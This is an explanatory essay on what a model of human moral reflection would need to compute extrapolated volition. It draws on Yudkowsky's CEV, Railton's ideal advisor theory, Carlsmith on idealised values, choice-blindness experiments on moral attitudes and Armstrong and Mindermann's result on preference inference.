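# What a predictive model of human moral reflection must contain to compute extrapolated volition

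## What extrapolated volition asks a model to predict

Extrapolated volition is what a person would want if they knew more, reasoned better and had more control over themselves. Philosophers have long used similar ideas to explain what makes a life or an outcome good. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), proposed that a very powerful AI should act on the extrapolated volition of humankind rather than on a list of values its programmers favoured. Such an AI would have to work out what people would want under conditions that have never held, so it would need a model of how people change their minds.

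In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) begins with a man called Fred and two boxes, A and B, exactly one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A does what he said without helping him. Yudkowsky describes the problem in several ways: Fred will be disappointed, he will predictably later wish he had taken box B, he wanted the diamond all along, and he would have chosen box B had he known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's *decision* and box B his *volition*.

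With the boxes, all of these descriptions agree, and some are easy to check: give Fred box A and watch his face.

In the harder case, Fred decides to kill a man called Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and needs to be stopped. Yudkowsky supposes that an observer can look inside Fred's mind. Fred believes that hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill. He also hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody, and this hope will deepen over the years, even after he learns that such beings are a myth. The history of his mind shows that he wants Steve dead because he hates him, and that his stated reason is a rationalisation. If his hatred faded, he would repudiate the plan and be horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky concludes that the killing is not part of Fred's volition.

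The verdict here depends on a claim about what causes Fred's wish, a forecast of how his hopes for himself will develop, and a guess about a calmer Fred who does not exist, so watching his reaction will not settle it. Yudkowsky remarks that if people routinely modified themselves, Fred's regret after losing his hatred would look much like his regret over choosing the wrong box. People don't routinely do this, so the two predictions rest on very different kinds of evidence.

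### The 2004 definition, clause by clause

The first condition in Yudkowsky's definition is that we "knew more". This is the box case, where the model must predict what a person would ask for if they knew one more fact and nothing else changed.

"Thought faster" gives a person more thinking but no new facts. Yudkowsky imagines someone with an elaborate scheme of ropes and sticks for getting a banana, who after another week of thought would see and prefer a simple method with three ropes and a teddy bear. He says he arbitrarily extends the phrase to cover thinking smarter as well, with more neurons or more computing power. The extension matters for prediction because researchers can observe what happens when people spend an extra week on a problem, but nobody has observed what happens when a person is given more neurons.

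The next clause, "were more the people we wished we were", brings in second-order wishes, which are wishes about one's own desires or character, such as Fred's hope to stop hating. This condition can make a person easier or harder to predict. Someone torn between living in Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were a nicer person. But if someone has not settled what kind of person to become, every later choice that depends on this is also uncertain.

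The phrase "had grown up farther together" means the model has to cover conversation and social influence as well as solitary thought. Yudkowsky does not want a forecast of the person Fred would become by making all his decisions alone in a padded cell, because people predictably talk to, imitate and argue with each other, and some of that makes them kinder. The model also has to leave some influences out, and his example is a search for the most appealing trash-talk television. He grants that social interaction is probably intractable for real-world prediction, but thinks it is no more intractable than a single person's volition.

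Most of the remaining clauses concern how to combine many people's volitions and when a combined wish is strong and consistent enough to act on. One also applies to a single person, and says the extrapolation should proceed as that person would wish it to. The procedure therefore determines whether Fred wants a given desire counted at all before it determines what his volition contains.

Yudkowsky calls the whole procedure the *dynamic*. It takes in knowledge about a person, either a complete readout of the brain or an approximate model of the mind, along with whatever else the system knows (such as which box holds the diamond). It returns a volition. He calls the step in between "something complicated" and acknowledges that naming a process a "volition-extrapolating dynamic" doesn't guarantee that it extrapolates volition, since someone could give that name to a process that replaces Fred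 with a potted plant and decodes the waving of the leaves.

In his answers to readers' questions, he defines the target more precisely. The dynamic should approximate what would happen if somebody upgraded a person's mind by inserting new knowledge, had the person think for a year, and observed what they believed after fifty more years of growing up. The volition is then a matter of fact, which a system can predict more or less accurately. The system need not simulate every detail, and a simulation detailed enough to be a person would raise a moral problem of its own.

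### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky did not expect these predictions to give single, clear answers, and he named three quantities to describe how they fall short. He called these quantities ad hoc and planned to replace them when he had a better theory.

*Spread* is how unpredictable or variable the result is. If the best available forecast gives you a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, that is spread, whether the uncertainty comes from quantum randomness, unknown facts or a calculation too long to finish. *Muddle* is self-contradiction. A person who would not want the banana if they got it, but would complain if they didn't, is muddled about bananas, and more computing power will not resolve the contradiction. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now, and how firm the steps leading to it were. Fred's preference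 for box B is at short distance, since he would agree as soon as he heard the reason. His repudiation of the killing is at medium distance, since he would agree only after long education and argument. At long distance, the present person would find the wish incomprehensible.

Spread varies from question to question within one mind. Yudkowsky imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer whose people have never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what code Fred would want a benevolent AI to have. Fred would need years of study to answer, and different possible Freds would write different programs. But Fred today, who may not even know what a paperclip is, would not want a machine that covered the solar system with them. A model could therefore predict his view of that machine quite well, even if it predicted the code he would want very poorly.

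The three quantities also limit how far anyone may act on a prediction. Yudkowsky wants distance, muddle and spread to weaken a positive instruction ("do this") much faster than a warning ("you will regret that"), and he wants the system to stop and fail visibly when there is too much chaos. He would give people even less freedom to act on their predictions about each other. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should not interfere, because people extrapolate each other badly and are too fond of interfering with others for their own good.

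### The later version in three parts

*Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, on the AI alignment and mathematics wiki Arbital, describes Yudkowsky's version of the theory. That version extrapolates an individual's volition in three directions: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and more *reflectivity*, meaning self-knowledge and to some degree self-control.

Each has a simple example. A friend asks for orange juice, the refrigerator holds only lemonade, and you bring lemonade because that is what the friend would ask for if they could see inside. Someone bent on revenge against the Capulets might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. In a lower-stakes version of Fred's case, a campaigner who wants to outlaw green shoes, out of what feels like goodness of heart, might drop the cause after seeing a printout of their own emotions that showed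 their bitterness.

Growing up together is no longer a separate condition. It now appears only in the Capulet example, where somebody sits down and talks with you. A modeller who worked only from the three headings could easily end up modelling a person who makes decisions alone in a padded cell, which Yudkowsky warned against.

The later version warns more explicitly that some things change a mind without being reasons. Arbital's example is a pattern of rotating spirals that in effect hacks the viewer's brain. The theory therefore needs conditions, which the person would themselves endorse, for telling valid arguments from arguments that merely change minds. A companion page, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, applies the same point to whole societies. Forecasting what civilisation will think in a thousand years is not enough, because the AI would itself affect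 the result (Yudkowsky had already worried in 2004 about an infinite recursion here), and because even without the AI, people might by then have wrecked their own minds while trying to improve them. An extrapolation therefore has to leave out some of the causes of change that an ordinary forecast of opinion includes.

### Two philosophical relatives

Reflective equilibrium is one of the proposal's two close precursors. Nelson Goodman used the method, without the name, to justify rules of inductive reasoning, and John Rawls named it and brought it into moral philosophy. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it, a person starts from *considered judgments*, made while reasonably well informed, not frightened or upset, and with nothing to gain from the answer, so Fred's verdict on Steve would not qualify. They look for general principles that fit those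 judgments, then adjust both until they agree. The narrow version only tidies up the initial judgments. The wide version also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories, and it leaves every judgment open to revision, though Rawls doubted that anyone could complete it. A predictive model needs much more than this method. Suppose Fred, in a calm hour, still thinks that some old revenge killing was right. That judgment clashes with his principle about hatred, and he can resolve the conflict by giving up either one. Reflective equilibrium only describes the state after the conflict is resolved, so predicting which one Fred would give up requires psychology.

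Extrapolated volition is also related to ideal advisor theories. Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), takes an actual person A and imagines A+, who has full information about A's body, mind, circumstances and history, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and no defects in reasoning about means and ends. What is good for A depends on what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's place. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse, so he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids instead. The test is what A+ would advise, rather than what A+ wants for himself, because their needs may differ. For example, A may badly need information that A+ already has. Rosati (1995) coined the label "Ideal Advisor" for such views, which she attributes to Rawls, Richard Brandt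 and Railton, with an earlier suggestion in Henry Sidgwick. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, says part of their appeal is that they tie a person's good to that person's own motivations, even if the circumstances that would bring those motivations out never occur. Critics dispute whether the idealised self has any authority over the real one, and Zhuang (2025) argues that Railton's account either lacks normative force or is circular.

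### What makes something good, and how to estimate it

These theories are about what goodness consists in, while a model of Fred produces an estimate. The two are easy to confuse, but Railton distinguishes them. Clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, his tastes and the drinks available, and those facts explain why Lonnie-Plus would recommend them. Railton compares this to radioactive decay. A perfectly informed observer might assign a probability of one fifth to a certain rate of decay in a lump of uranium, but the physics explains the observer's number, not the other way around.

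In Arbital's account, "right", as a person uses the word at a given moment, refers to whatever the extrapolation of that person's mind would return. The reference stays fixed if the mind later changes, so a pill that made you want to murder people would not make murder right. Nobody can run the full extrapolation in this definition, and a capable AI could at most approximate it using a good model of the person.

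The difference affects what the model is for. If Railton is right, the prediction of A+ is evidence about A's good, and sometimes a shortcut can replace it. A doctor who spots dehydration, for example, can help Lonnie without simulating anyone. On the Arbital view, any shortcut must estimate the result of the same extrapolation, so the prediction matters far more.

Predicting behaviour is only the first step in computing extrapolated volition. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky pointed out that an accurate model of someone about to drink a glass of bleach by mistake will predict that they drink it. To work out that it should give them water instead, the system has to separate what the person values from what they believe, replace the false beliefs with true ones, and run the model again. He added that an accurate model of human decisions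 would be very messy, and that extracting a volition from it is not a trivial problem.

### Five parts of a model

To predict extrapolated volition, a model needs a *starting state*, which describes the person's present beliefs, values, emotions and second-order wishes. It also needs *idealising conditions*, the hypothetical improvements under which the person reflects, and an *update rule* for how the state changes after a fact, an argument, an experience or a conversation. It needs a test for *endorsed change*, meaning change that happens in a way the person would accept as legitimate. Its output should be a *distribution of outcomes*, because Yudkowsky wanted a range of possibilities.

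The person starts in state s₀. The idealising conditions fix a series of inputs x₁, x₂, …, x_T, along with the time, ability and self-control available to the person. The update rule gives the probability P(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, xₜ) of each new state given the previous state and the new input. The test accepts or rejects each step. The output is a distribution over what the person wants in the final state s_T, computed from histories in which every step passes.

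| Part | Fred and the boxes | Fred and Steve |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Wants the diamond; believes it is in box A; has no attachment to either box | Hates Steve; believes hatred never justifies killing; hopes to become someone who hates nobody; sincerely gives a different reason for the plan |
| Idealising conditions | One true fact about the boxes | Less hatred, a clear view of his own motives, the truth about celestial beings, years of further growth |
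| Update rule | The belief changes and the desire stays as it was | The hope to stop hating outlives the myth; the wish to kill fades with the hatred |
| Test for endorsed change | Fred would accept a look inside the boxes | Fred already hopes to hate less, so he can accept the change as his own; he might not accept a drug that left him indifferent to everyone |
| Distribution of outcomes | Nearly all the probability on box B | Depends on how many possible Freds still want Steve dead once they are calm |

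The extrapolation in the box column is almost trivial, so people skip it and say that Fred wants box B. The update rule does the most in the Steve column, where it has to chain many changes together. Railton thought that ordinary knowledge about how small changes in belief alter desires might extend step by step to A+ if the order of the changes made no difference, which he called a big "if".

Yudkowsky's telling of the Steve case also stipulates things that a real model would have to infer. In his version, Fred's talk of protecting others is rationalisation, and a calmer Fred would be horrified. But Steve may really hurt people, and a Fred who had lost his hatred might conclude from the same facts that somebody still has to stop Steve, perhaps by killing him, perhaps some other way. To put a probability on each of these outcomes, the model must estimate how much of Fred's reason would still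 hold without the hatred, and Fred's own account of his motives is poor evidence of that.

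## Which hypothetical conditions and which changes of mind count

The question of what Fred would want done about Steve if he thought about it for longer could describe many different experiments, because it leaves the conditions of his thinking unspecified. A researcher would have to decide whether Fred gets a week or fifty years, and whether he spends that time alone, with his friends, or with the people Steve has hurt. Somebody would also have to choose which arguments he hears and in what order, and whether he keeps the brain he has or gets the extra neurons that Yudkowsky's definition allows.

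The order in which someone hears the same accounts can matter a great deal. Suppose Fred hears a woman describe what Steve did to her, and an old man describe how a feud emptied his village. If he hears the woman first, he may get so angry that the old man sounds like a coward. If he hears the old man first, he may listen to the woman and want a trial. He hears the same two true accounts either way, but he ends up in a different state. Ten such conversations can come in 3,628,800 orders. Railton hoped to reach A+ through a chain of small changes, which depended on the order making no difference.

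A model could average over the possible conditions, but the average would be hard to interpret. Suppose 90 per cent of the possible Freds who spend a year alone stop wanting to kill Steve, but only 30 per cent of those who spend it among Steve's victims do. Weighting the two conditions equally gives 60 per cent. Much of the uncertainty behind that figure comes from the choice of weights, not from ordinary spread among the possible Freds. No observed frequency can settle the weights, because Fred will not live through either year. It is more honest to report both figures, each with its conditions.

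### Why no procedure stands out

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith examines the view that a thing is valuable for a person because they would favour it after some idealising procedure, which had been roughly his own best guess about what value is. He looks for something that could pick out the right conditions for that procedure.

He imagines a robot called Clippy whose goal, making paperclips, is stored in a known place in its software. Clippy's engineers could make it smarter and better informed, then check that the goal was still there. A person's values have no such known location. Fred's loyalties, habits, beliefs and cravings are tangled together, and the point of idealising is to make them coherent. So nobody can judge a procedure by whether it preserved Fred's values, because on this view his values are whatever the procedure returns.

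Nobody can judge an idealisation by its accuracy either. In 2005 the philosopher David Enoch asked why someone who thinks idealised attitudes create the facts about what is good for a person should idealise at all. Carlsmith cites his comparison with telling the time. There is a correct time, so you have good reason to trust a person with sharp eyes and a working watch. But on this view there are no independent facts about Fred's good for his idealised attitudes to get right, so it is unclear why the attitudes he would have if he were calm and well informed should outrank the ones he has now.

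One view is that information matters because it helps people get what they already want. Lonnie, for example, wants to feel better, and he can once he knows he is dehydrated. Carlsmith accepts this but thinks it covers too little. He lists eight cases in which someone's present attitudes seem mistaken, and the only one that fits easily is about a man who wants his puppy to be happy when the puppy is really a robot that feels nothing. In another case, a woman is passionate about a cause because she wants to impress a friend, and she would drop it if she knew this. The facts about her motives don't settle what she should do, since many people have joined a cause to please a friend and then stayed for better reasons.

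Full information is still the condition Carlsmith finds most tempting, because someone who had it would not be missing anything the world could tell them. But no human brain could hold it. He imagines "galaxy Joe", a successor to himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world consists of light bouncing between tiny mirrors in patterns that compute something the present Joe can't understand. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness, and that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. The present Joe can't tell whether his successor has seen something precious or gone off the rails. (Whether any single mind could compare so many possible lives is a separate difficulty.)

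Even if Galaxy Joe knew everything, he would also still have to decide how far to trust a simple principle against a strong intuition, or what to do when two things he loves conflict. If the facts Joe has now don't determine what he should want for its own sake, having all of them won't either. His decisions may also depend on how he reached full information. Carlsmith points out that in ordinary life you might meet someone who loves the Stoics and cryptocurrency, move to Delaware with her, read Seneca and fall in with libertarians. Enough learning might or might not erase the effects of such accidents. Some people would leave the decisions to a "moral parliament", in which copies of the person or representatives of different views argue and vote, but somebody would still have to write the voting rules.

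Carlsmith sees several problems with letting Fred choose the procedure himself, based on his second-order wishes about what kind of person to become. Letting him choose is the natural reading of "more the people we wished we were", but Fred may be as torn about which self to become as he is about Steve. Even if he isn't, his wish to be rid of his hatred is one more desire, and it is unclear why it should override the hatred. Arbital concedes a similar point, that giving a person more self-control raises the question of which parts of the self should control the others.

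Treating Fred's present view of the procedure as final is also dangerous, because some people would choose to fix their beliefs early and stop asking questions, and so would stay ignorant for good. Carlsmith observes that in practice people criticise their own methods. If you learn that your favourite way of reflecting would make you give up something you cherish, you may decide that the method is wrong.

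Carlsmith concludes that at some point a person has to choose, and that the choice partly makes them who they are. A friend of his was upset that his idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replies that the friend is free to reject that self and the procedure that produced it. What the friend would become under given conditions is a fact about him, but he still has to decide how to respond to it.

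In 2004, Yudkowsky thought it unlikely that there was one grand theory that would settle moral questions, and he expected people to find many answers by making the decisions. He added that we can't consult our volitions if we know no other way to answer such questions.

This weakens the claim that an AI has discovered what Fred wants when it has picked one of several reasonable procedures and predicted where it leads. Fred may still be predictable, just as you can often guess whom a friend will marry even though the marriage is the friend's choice.

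The choice of procedure matters least where the procedures agree. Carlsmith thinks that few of his possible selves, if any, would want to eat as many bricks as they can or fill the universe with helium, so he can call those goals mistakes without deciding which self is the ideal one. A modeller could look for this kind of agreement by varying how long people reflect, who is around them and the order in which they hear the arguments, then keeping the conclusions that stay the same. For example, Fred might refuse to kill a harmless stranger under every set of conditions, but his judgment about Steve might depend on who was around him.

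### Persuasion and manipulation

Once the conditions are fixed, the model still needs a way to determine which of the resulting changes of mind should count. Suppose Fred spends an evening either considering a good argument for mercy or staring at Arbital's rotating spirals, and either one would raise the probability that he favours mercy from 0.1 to 0.9. A system trained only to predict attitudes would correctly predict the same change in both cases. Better training data would make both predictions more accurate, but it wouldn't provide a reason to exclude either change.

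A system could do better by checking arguments as well as predicting their effects, as Arbital's version of the theory requires. If a fiery speaker convinces Fred that two and two make five, the system can discard that change of mind because the conclusion is false. It can also discard changes that depend on a forged letter or a bad inference.

Many changes in values would pass such a check. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. She now sees the book as a kind of brainwashing, but after reading it she would think she had learned a better way to live from it. She can predict her conversion perfectly and still not know whether to read the book. Carlsmith also imagines a machine that produces bliss so rewarding that its users come to think such bliss is the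 highest good, and they regard this as something they have learned.

Another possible sign of manipulation is that the method would have worked for any message. If the speaker could have talked Fred into the opposite view just as easily, Fred has reason to distrust him. A good predictor can check this by changing the message, keeping the speaker, music and lighting the same, and seeing whether Fred is still persuaded. But as Carlsmith points out, people love the town they grew up in and would have loved a different one if they had grown up there, and few of them think that anyone has tricked them. The check would also miss manipulative messages that work only because of what they say.

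The remaining option is to count a change as endorsed if the person accepts how it came about. The result depends on which version of the person the model uses for this test.

| Who has to approve | Does the egoist novel pass? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person before the change | No | Someone brought up to fear doubt can veto every good argument |
| The person after the change | Yes | Successful brainwashing passes too |
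| Both | No | The earlier self keeps its veto |
| A wiser version of the person | It depends on how they became wiser, and perhaps on whether they have read the novel | Somebody has to approve the steps that produced the wiser version |

Requiring a person to approve a change of mind both before and after it happens is the most cautious of these options, but it would also block changes that many people are later glad of, such as losing a prejudice they once defended.

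### The regress and two replies

All these versions of the test rely on attitudes that earlier influences shaped. Suppose Fred's elders taught him as a child that outsiders' arguments are dangerous, and he now rejects the old man's story because an outsider told it. If you ask Fred whether he approves of his upbringing, he will answer by the standards it gave him. You could try to consult a younger Fred, but a young enough Fred has no view about which kinds of persuasion are legitimate.

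Appealing to a wiser Fred leads to the same difficulty. Carlsmith compares it to saying that the best voting procedure is the one that the best voting procedure would elect. A procedure can easily produce approval of itself. For example, someone who could brainwash you into wanting only paperclips could also make you remember the brainwashing as a moment of insight.

He also imagines adding supervisors. Ten copies of him think for a thousand years, and they take no step that another ten copies would reject after thinking about it for a thousand years. He immediately wonders why he should use ten copies and not a hundred, and who would check the supervisors.

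A commenter on the essay, probably the AI researcher Paul Christiano, suggests taking small steps, with the people at each step approving the next. The commenter mentions sketching a similar process in a 2012 post, which fits Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). We would start with changes we already have good reason to trust, such as removing the risk of extinction or some kinds of destructive conflict, and let the people in that safer position decide on further improvements. They could probably do this better than we can while we are busy fending off disasters. Carlsmith agrees that this is a reasonable way to decide whom to defer to.

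Small steps work best when there are few of them. Suppose each approval has an independent one per cent chance of letting through a change that corrupts later approvals. The chance that nothing has gone wrong is about 90 per cent after ten steps and about 37 per cent after a hundred. Fred could sincerely and carefully approve each of a hundred small changes, yet be appalled if you showed him at the start the person he would become. The commenter expects the method to become much less useful soon after people have fixed the most urgent and obvious problems, and says that even the simple early steps involve value judgments, because people have conflicting desires and an early improvement can shift the balance between them.

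Yudkowsky replies that the programmers don't need to get the test right the first time. He proposes an *initial dynamic*, a starting procedure good enough to work out what procedure people would want for extrapolating their volition. It can then rewrite itself or replace itself with something else entirely. In Fred's case, the initial dynamic might start by requiring his approval beforehand, then loosen that rule after predicting that a better-informed Fred would find it too strict.

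The loosening still depends on what the first version of the test counts as being better informed. Yudkowsky says that the process can't start from nothing and that the programmers choose where it begins. He admits that different satisfactory starting definitions may settle at different endpoints, each consistent by its own standards, though they may also all end up in much the same place. He suggests that the system could survey the possible starting points and endpoints to see whether one obviously stands out. But Carlsmith found consistency by one's own standards too easy to achieve, and judging whether an option stands out requires some standard.

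Yudkowsky offers two precautions. He wanted the starting procedure to avoid one-way steps, because some rules are harder to remove than to add. For this reason, a first test that forbade people to question it would be a bad choice, however wise its other rules were. He also said, in a remark on the LessWrong wiki, that if there are several possible endpoints, the AI should keep acceptable options open and not pick one itself. This protects Fred from a premature answer, but somebody still has to decide which options are acceptable.

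### How easily people endorse a view they did not hold

The regress would worry a modeller less if people could reliably recognise their own moral views. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tested this with a magic trick in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. In a park, 160 passers-by volunteered to fill in a questionnaire on a clipboard. Of these, 81 rated twelve general moral principles, and 79 rated twelve issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. The scale ran from 1 (complete disagreement) to 9 (complete agreement).

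Some of the statements on the first page were on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants folded the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and came off, exposing new statements underneath but leaving the ratings in place. Someone who had firmly agreed that the state should forbid email surveillance now found the same mark next to a statement that the state should permit it. The experimenter asked each participant to read three of their answers aloud and explain them, and two of the three now meant the opposite of what the participant had said.

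Participants corrected 44 per cent of the reversed principles and 50 per cent of the reversed issues, even counting people who said only afterwards that something had felt wrong. 69 per cent of participants accepted at least one reversal. Three raters who didn't know the original answers judged transcripts of the explanations. For 53 per cent of participants, all three raters agreed that the person had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

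The reversals that people missed moved their answers by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. Participants were more likely to notice reversals of stronger answers, but they still missed 31 per cent of the reversals of answers at the very ends of the scale. People who said that they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing reversals than anyone else. Politically active participants noticed more reversals when the questions were about current issues than when they were about abstract principles, so involvement with a question may help people notice reversals more than a sense of conviction does.

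Some participants may have noticed a change and been too polite to say so. Hall and colleagues tried to make corrections easy by setting no time limit, disclaiming any political agenda and asking several times at the end whether anything had seemed odd. Those who caught a change usually assumed they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. Participants' trust that the recorded answers were their own may explain more than politeness does. If you believe you wrote down a considered answer a few minutes ago, it is sensible to assume you had reasons and to try to reconstruct them.

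The moral experiment did not measure whether the new views lasted, and the researchers told everyone about the trick at the end. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) says that in earlier work people sometimes came to like a switched option more within seconds. Researchers call the effect *choice blindness*, and *Choice blindness in financial decision making* lists studies that found it in consumer choices, political preferences and psychiatric self-diagnosis.

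For a model of Fred, this means that asking "is this your view, and why do you hold it?" is a poor test of whether he endorses a change of mind. Many participants would have said yes and given a decent argument for a view that the experimenters had assigned to them with a glued slip. The experiment is less informative about a more demanding test, in which people know how their view came about. Participants didn't know about the slip when they defended the reversed answers, and Hall and colleagues do not report asking which view they kept after they found out.

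### What people would have to be asked

To build the more demanding test, a modeller would need data on what people think of different ways of changing their minds. Researchers could first ask people which routes to a new opinion they would accept, such as an evening with a friend who disagrees, a novel, a week without sleep at a retreat, a drug, or a long exchange with a chatbot. Some participants would then go through one of the harmless routes, and the researchers would ask them again, telling half of them exactly how the change had come about. The researchers could compare the answers from before and after to see how often the rows of the table above conflict in practice.

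The researchers would also have to separate people's judgment of how a view changed from their judgment of the resulting view. One group of participants would read about a ten-hour seminar that ends in support for the death penalty, and another would read about the same seminar ending in opposition to it. If people approve of the seminar only when it leads to the view they already hold, their judgment of the seminar adds nothing to their judgment of the issue, and a model can't use it to decide which changes are legitimate.

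Finally, these judgments might be as easy to reverse as the moral opinions were. Hall and colleagues warn that people's reports about their own attitudes, such as how certain they are, tend to mix several different things when examined closely by psychologists. They leave open whether such reports could be switched too. Somebody could test this by running the clipboard experiment on statements like "I would want to know if a friend had changed my mind by flattering me", then asking the same people again some months later, after they had learned about the glue.

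## Describing a person's present beliefs, values and wishes about themselves

If people will defend an answer that an experimenter swapped in, their starting state is hard to describe, but the forecast depends on describing it correctly. Two men might both want Steve dead. One believes that Steve killed his brother, and would give up the plan if he learned that somebody else did it. The other has hated Steve since they were boys and would soon find a new reason to want him dead. A model that recorded only that each man wants Steve dead would predict the same future for both.

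### What the starting state must hold

The starting state must include Fred's factual beliefs, with a probability for each, because a new fact will usually change a hunch more than a belief he is certain of. It must also include his values, and separate what he values for its own sake from what he values as a means. Fred wants box A only for the diamond, but if he wants revenge for its own sake, proof that killing Steve would protect nobody won't remove that wish.

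Fred's emotional dispositions include what makes him angry, how angry he gets and how long it lasts, though these may not show when nothing provokes him. His second-order wishes need separate entries, because he can hate Steve and wish he didn't.

Each entry also needs a strength, and one number may not be enough, because how much a person would sacrifice for something is different from how well their commitment would survive a challenge. Fred might give his savings to a cause on Friday and drop it on Monday after a single good argument. Luttrell and Togans (2020) note in *The Stability of Moralized Attitudes Over Time* that attitudes tend to hold up better under direct challenge when people see them as moral. But asking people a general question about how strong their views are won't work, since their replies didn't predict who noticed the answers that Hall and colleagues had reversed.

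Fred may not have a complete ranking of everything he might want, though a ranking would be simpler to store. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that some of their preferences are incomplete. If Fred has never compared putting Steve on trial with sending him into exile, he may not rank them yet, and may have only the concerns he would draw on if somebody asked.

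| Part of the state | Behaviour | Self-report | Recorded text | Brain measurement | What records may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual beliefs | Bets and searches, if his aims are clear | Direct answers, with probabilities | What he claimed, and when | Perhaps whether he recognises a face or place | Beliefs he never had reason to mention |
| Things valued for themselves | What he pursues after the other benefits have gone | His reasons, some of them rationalisations | Themes he returns to over the years | Signs of wanting or pleasure | Whether he would want it if it brought nothing else |
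| Things valued as means | What he drops when it stops working | What he says he wants it for | Plans and stated purposes | Probably little | Which goal a plan served, if it suited several |
| Emotional dispositions | Outbursts and things he avoids | His impression of his own temper | Angry letters, later apologies | The size of a reaction as it happens | Reactions to situations he has never met |
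| Second-order wishes | Avoiding friends who bring out his worst side | What he would like to want | Diaries and resolutions | Hard to interpret without asking him | Wishes he never put into words |
| Strength | What he gives up | Ratings and imagined trade-offs | Repetition and emphasis | The size of a response, on an uncertain scale | Trade-offs he never faced |

Self-report covers the widest range of a person's beliefs, values and wishes, but people don't always do what they say they would. *Moral-Dilemma Judgments*, a handbook chapter, describes the evidence linking answers to hypothetical dilemmas with real moral behaviour as mixed and inconclusive.

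Brain measurement might reveal something that Fred conceals. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) summarises research in which one pattern of neural activity encodes a sensation and "hedonic hotspots" in the brain trigger further activity that makes it pleasant. A scanner that detected this further activity might show that Fred enjoys imagining revenge, but somebody would still have to ask him whether he wants to be a man who enjoys it.

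### Why choosing box A does not show what Fred wants

Fred's choice of box A depends on both where he thinks the diamond is and whether he wants it, so we can infer little about either from the choice alone. Let *q* be the probability he gives to the diamond being in box A, and let *u* be how much more he values the diamond than an empty box. Box A is then worth *qu* to him and box B is worth (1 − *q*)*u*, so he prefers A whenever (2*q* − 1)*u* is positive. That happens if he wants the diamond and thinks it is in A, or if he dislikes diamonds and thinks it is in B.

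Researchers usually allow for some randomness. In the most common model, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call Boltzmann rationality, the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(*β* × expected utility), where *β* measures how reliably the person picks the better option. For Fred this gives

ln[P(A) / P(B)] = *β*(2*q* − 1)*u*.

Suppose he would choose A 88 times out of 100. The right-hand side is then about 2, and with *β* set to 1 all of these Freds fit:

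| Probability that the diamond is in A | Value of the diamond over an empty box | Box that would suit him, given that the diamond is in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 4 | B |
| 1 | 2 | B |
| 0.25 | −4 | A |

Watching a million such choices would measure the product more precisely without separating its parts.

An experimenter could open both lids. If Fred wants the diamond, he should then switch to B, but if he dislikes diamonds, he should stay with A. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers methods for inferring people's aims from their actions, says that experiments of this kind could separate explanations that fit ordinary behaviour equally well. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) shows that, under a particular choice model, researchers can also recover a subject's beliefs from choices between two cages if the experiment includes starting probabilities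 very close to 0 and 1.

Both methods assume something about how choices follow from beliefs and wants. If Fred switches to B, he may want the diamond. Or he may want an empty box and always pick the option he likes least. The second explanation is absurd, but it also fits every choice he makes.

### Armstrong and Mindermann's result

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this. They describe a person with a *reward function* R, which says how good each action is in each situation, and a *planner* p, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases, so Fred's mistake about the boxes is part of his planner. The result is a *policy* π = p(R), which specifies what the person does in every situation.

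"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" simplifies the observer's task by assuming perfect knowledge of the person's policy, π, and the environment. It assumes a finite set of actions, a deterministic policy and rewards between −1 and 1, but puts no limit on how irrational the person can be. For any reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and produces π anyway, so the behaviour rules out no reward function. Whatever the observer then does on the person's behalf, there is a possible reward function under which the loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

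Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Some absurd explanations are about as short as any can be. In one, the person cares about nothing and just follows π. In another, they get a reward of 1 for doing whatever they do and 0 for anything else.

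Any sensible explanation of a person's behaviour has an opposite of nearly the same length, which you get by reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner minimise it. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish a father who loves his children from one who wants to harm them but always fails.

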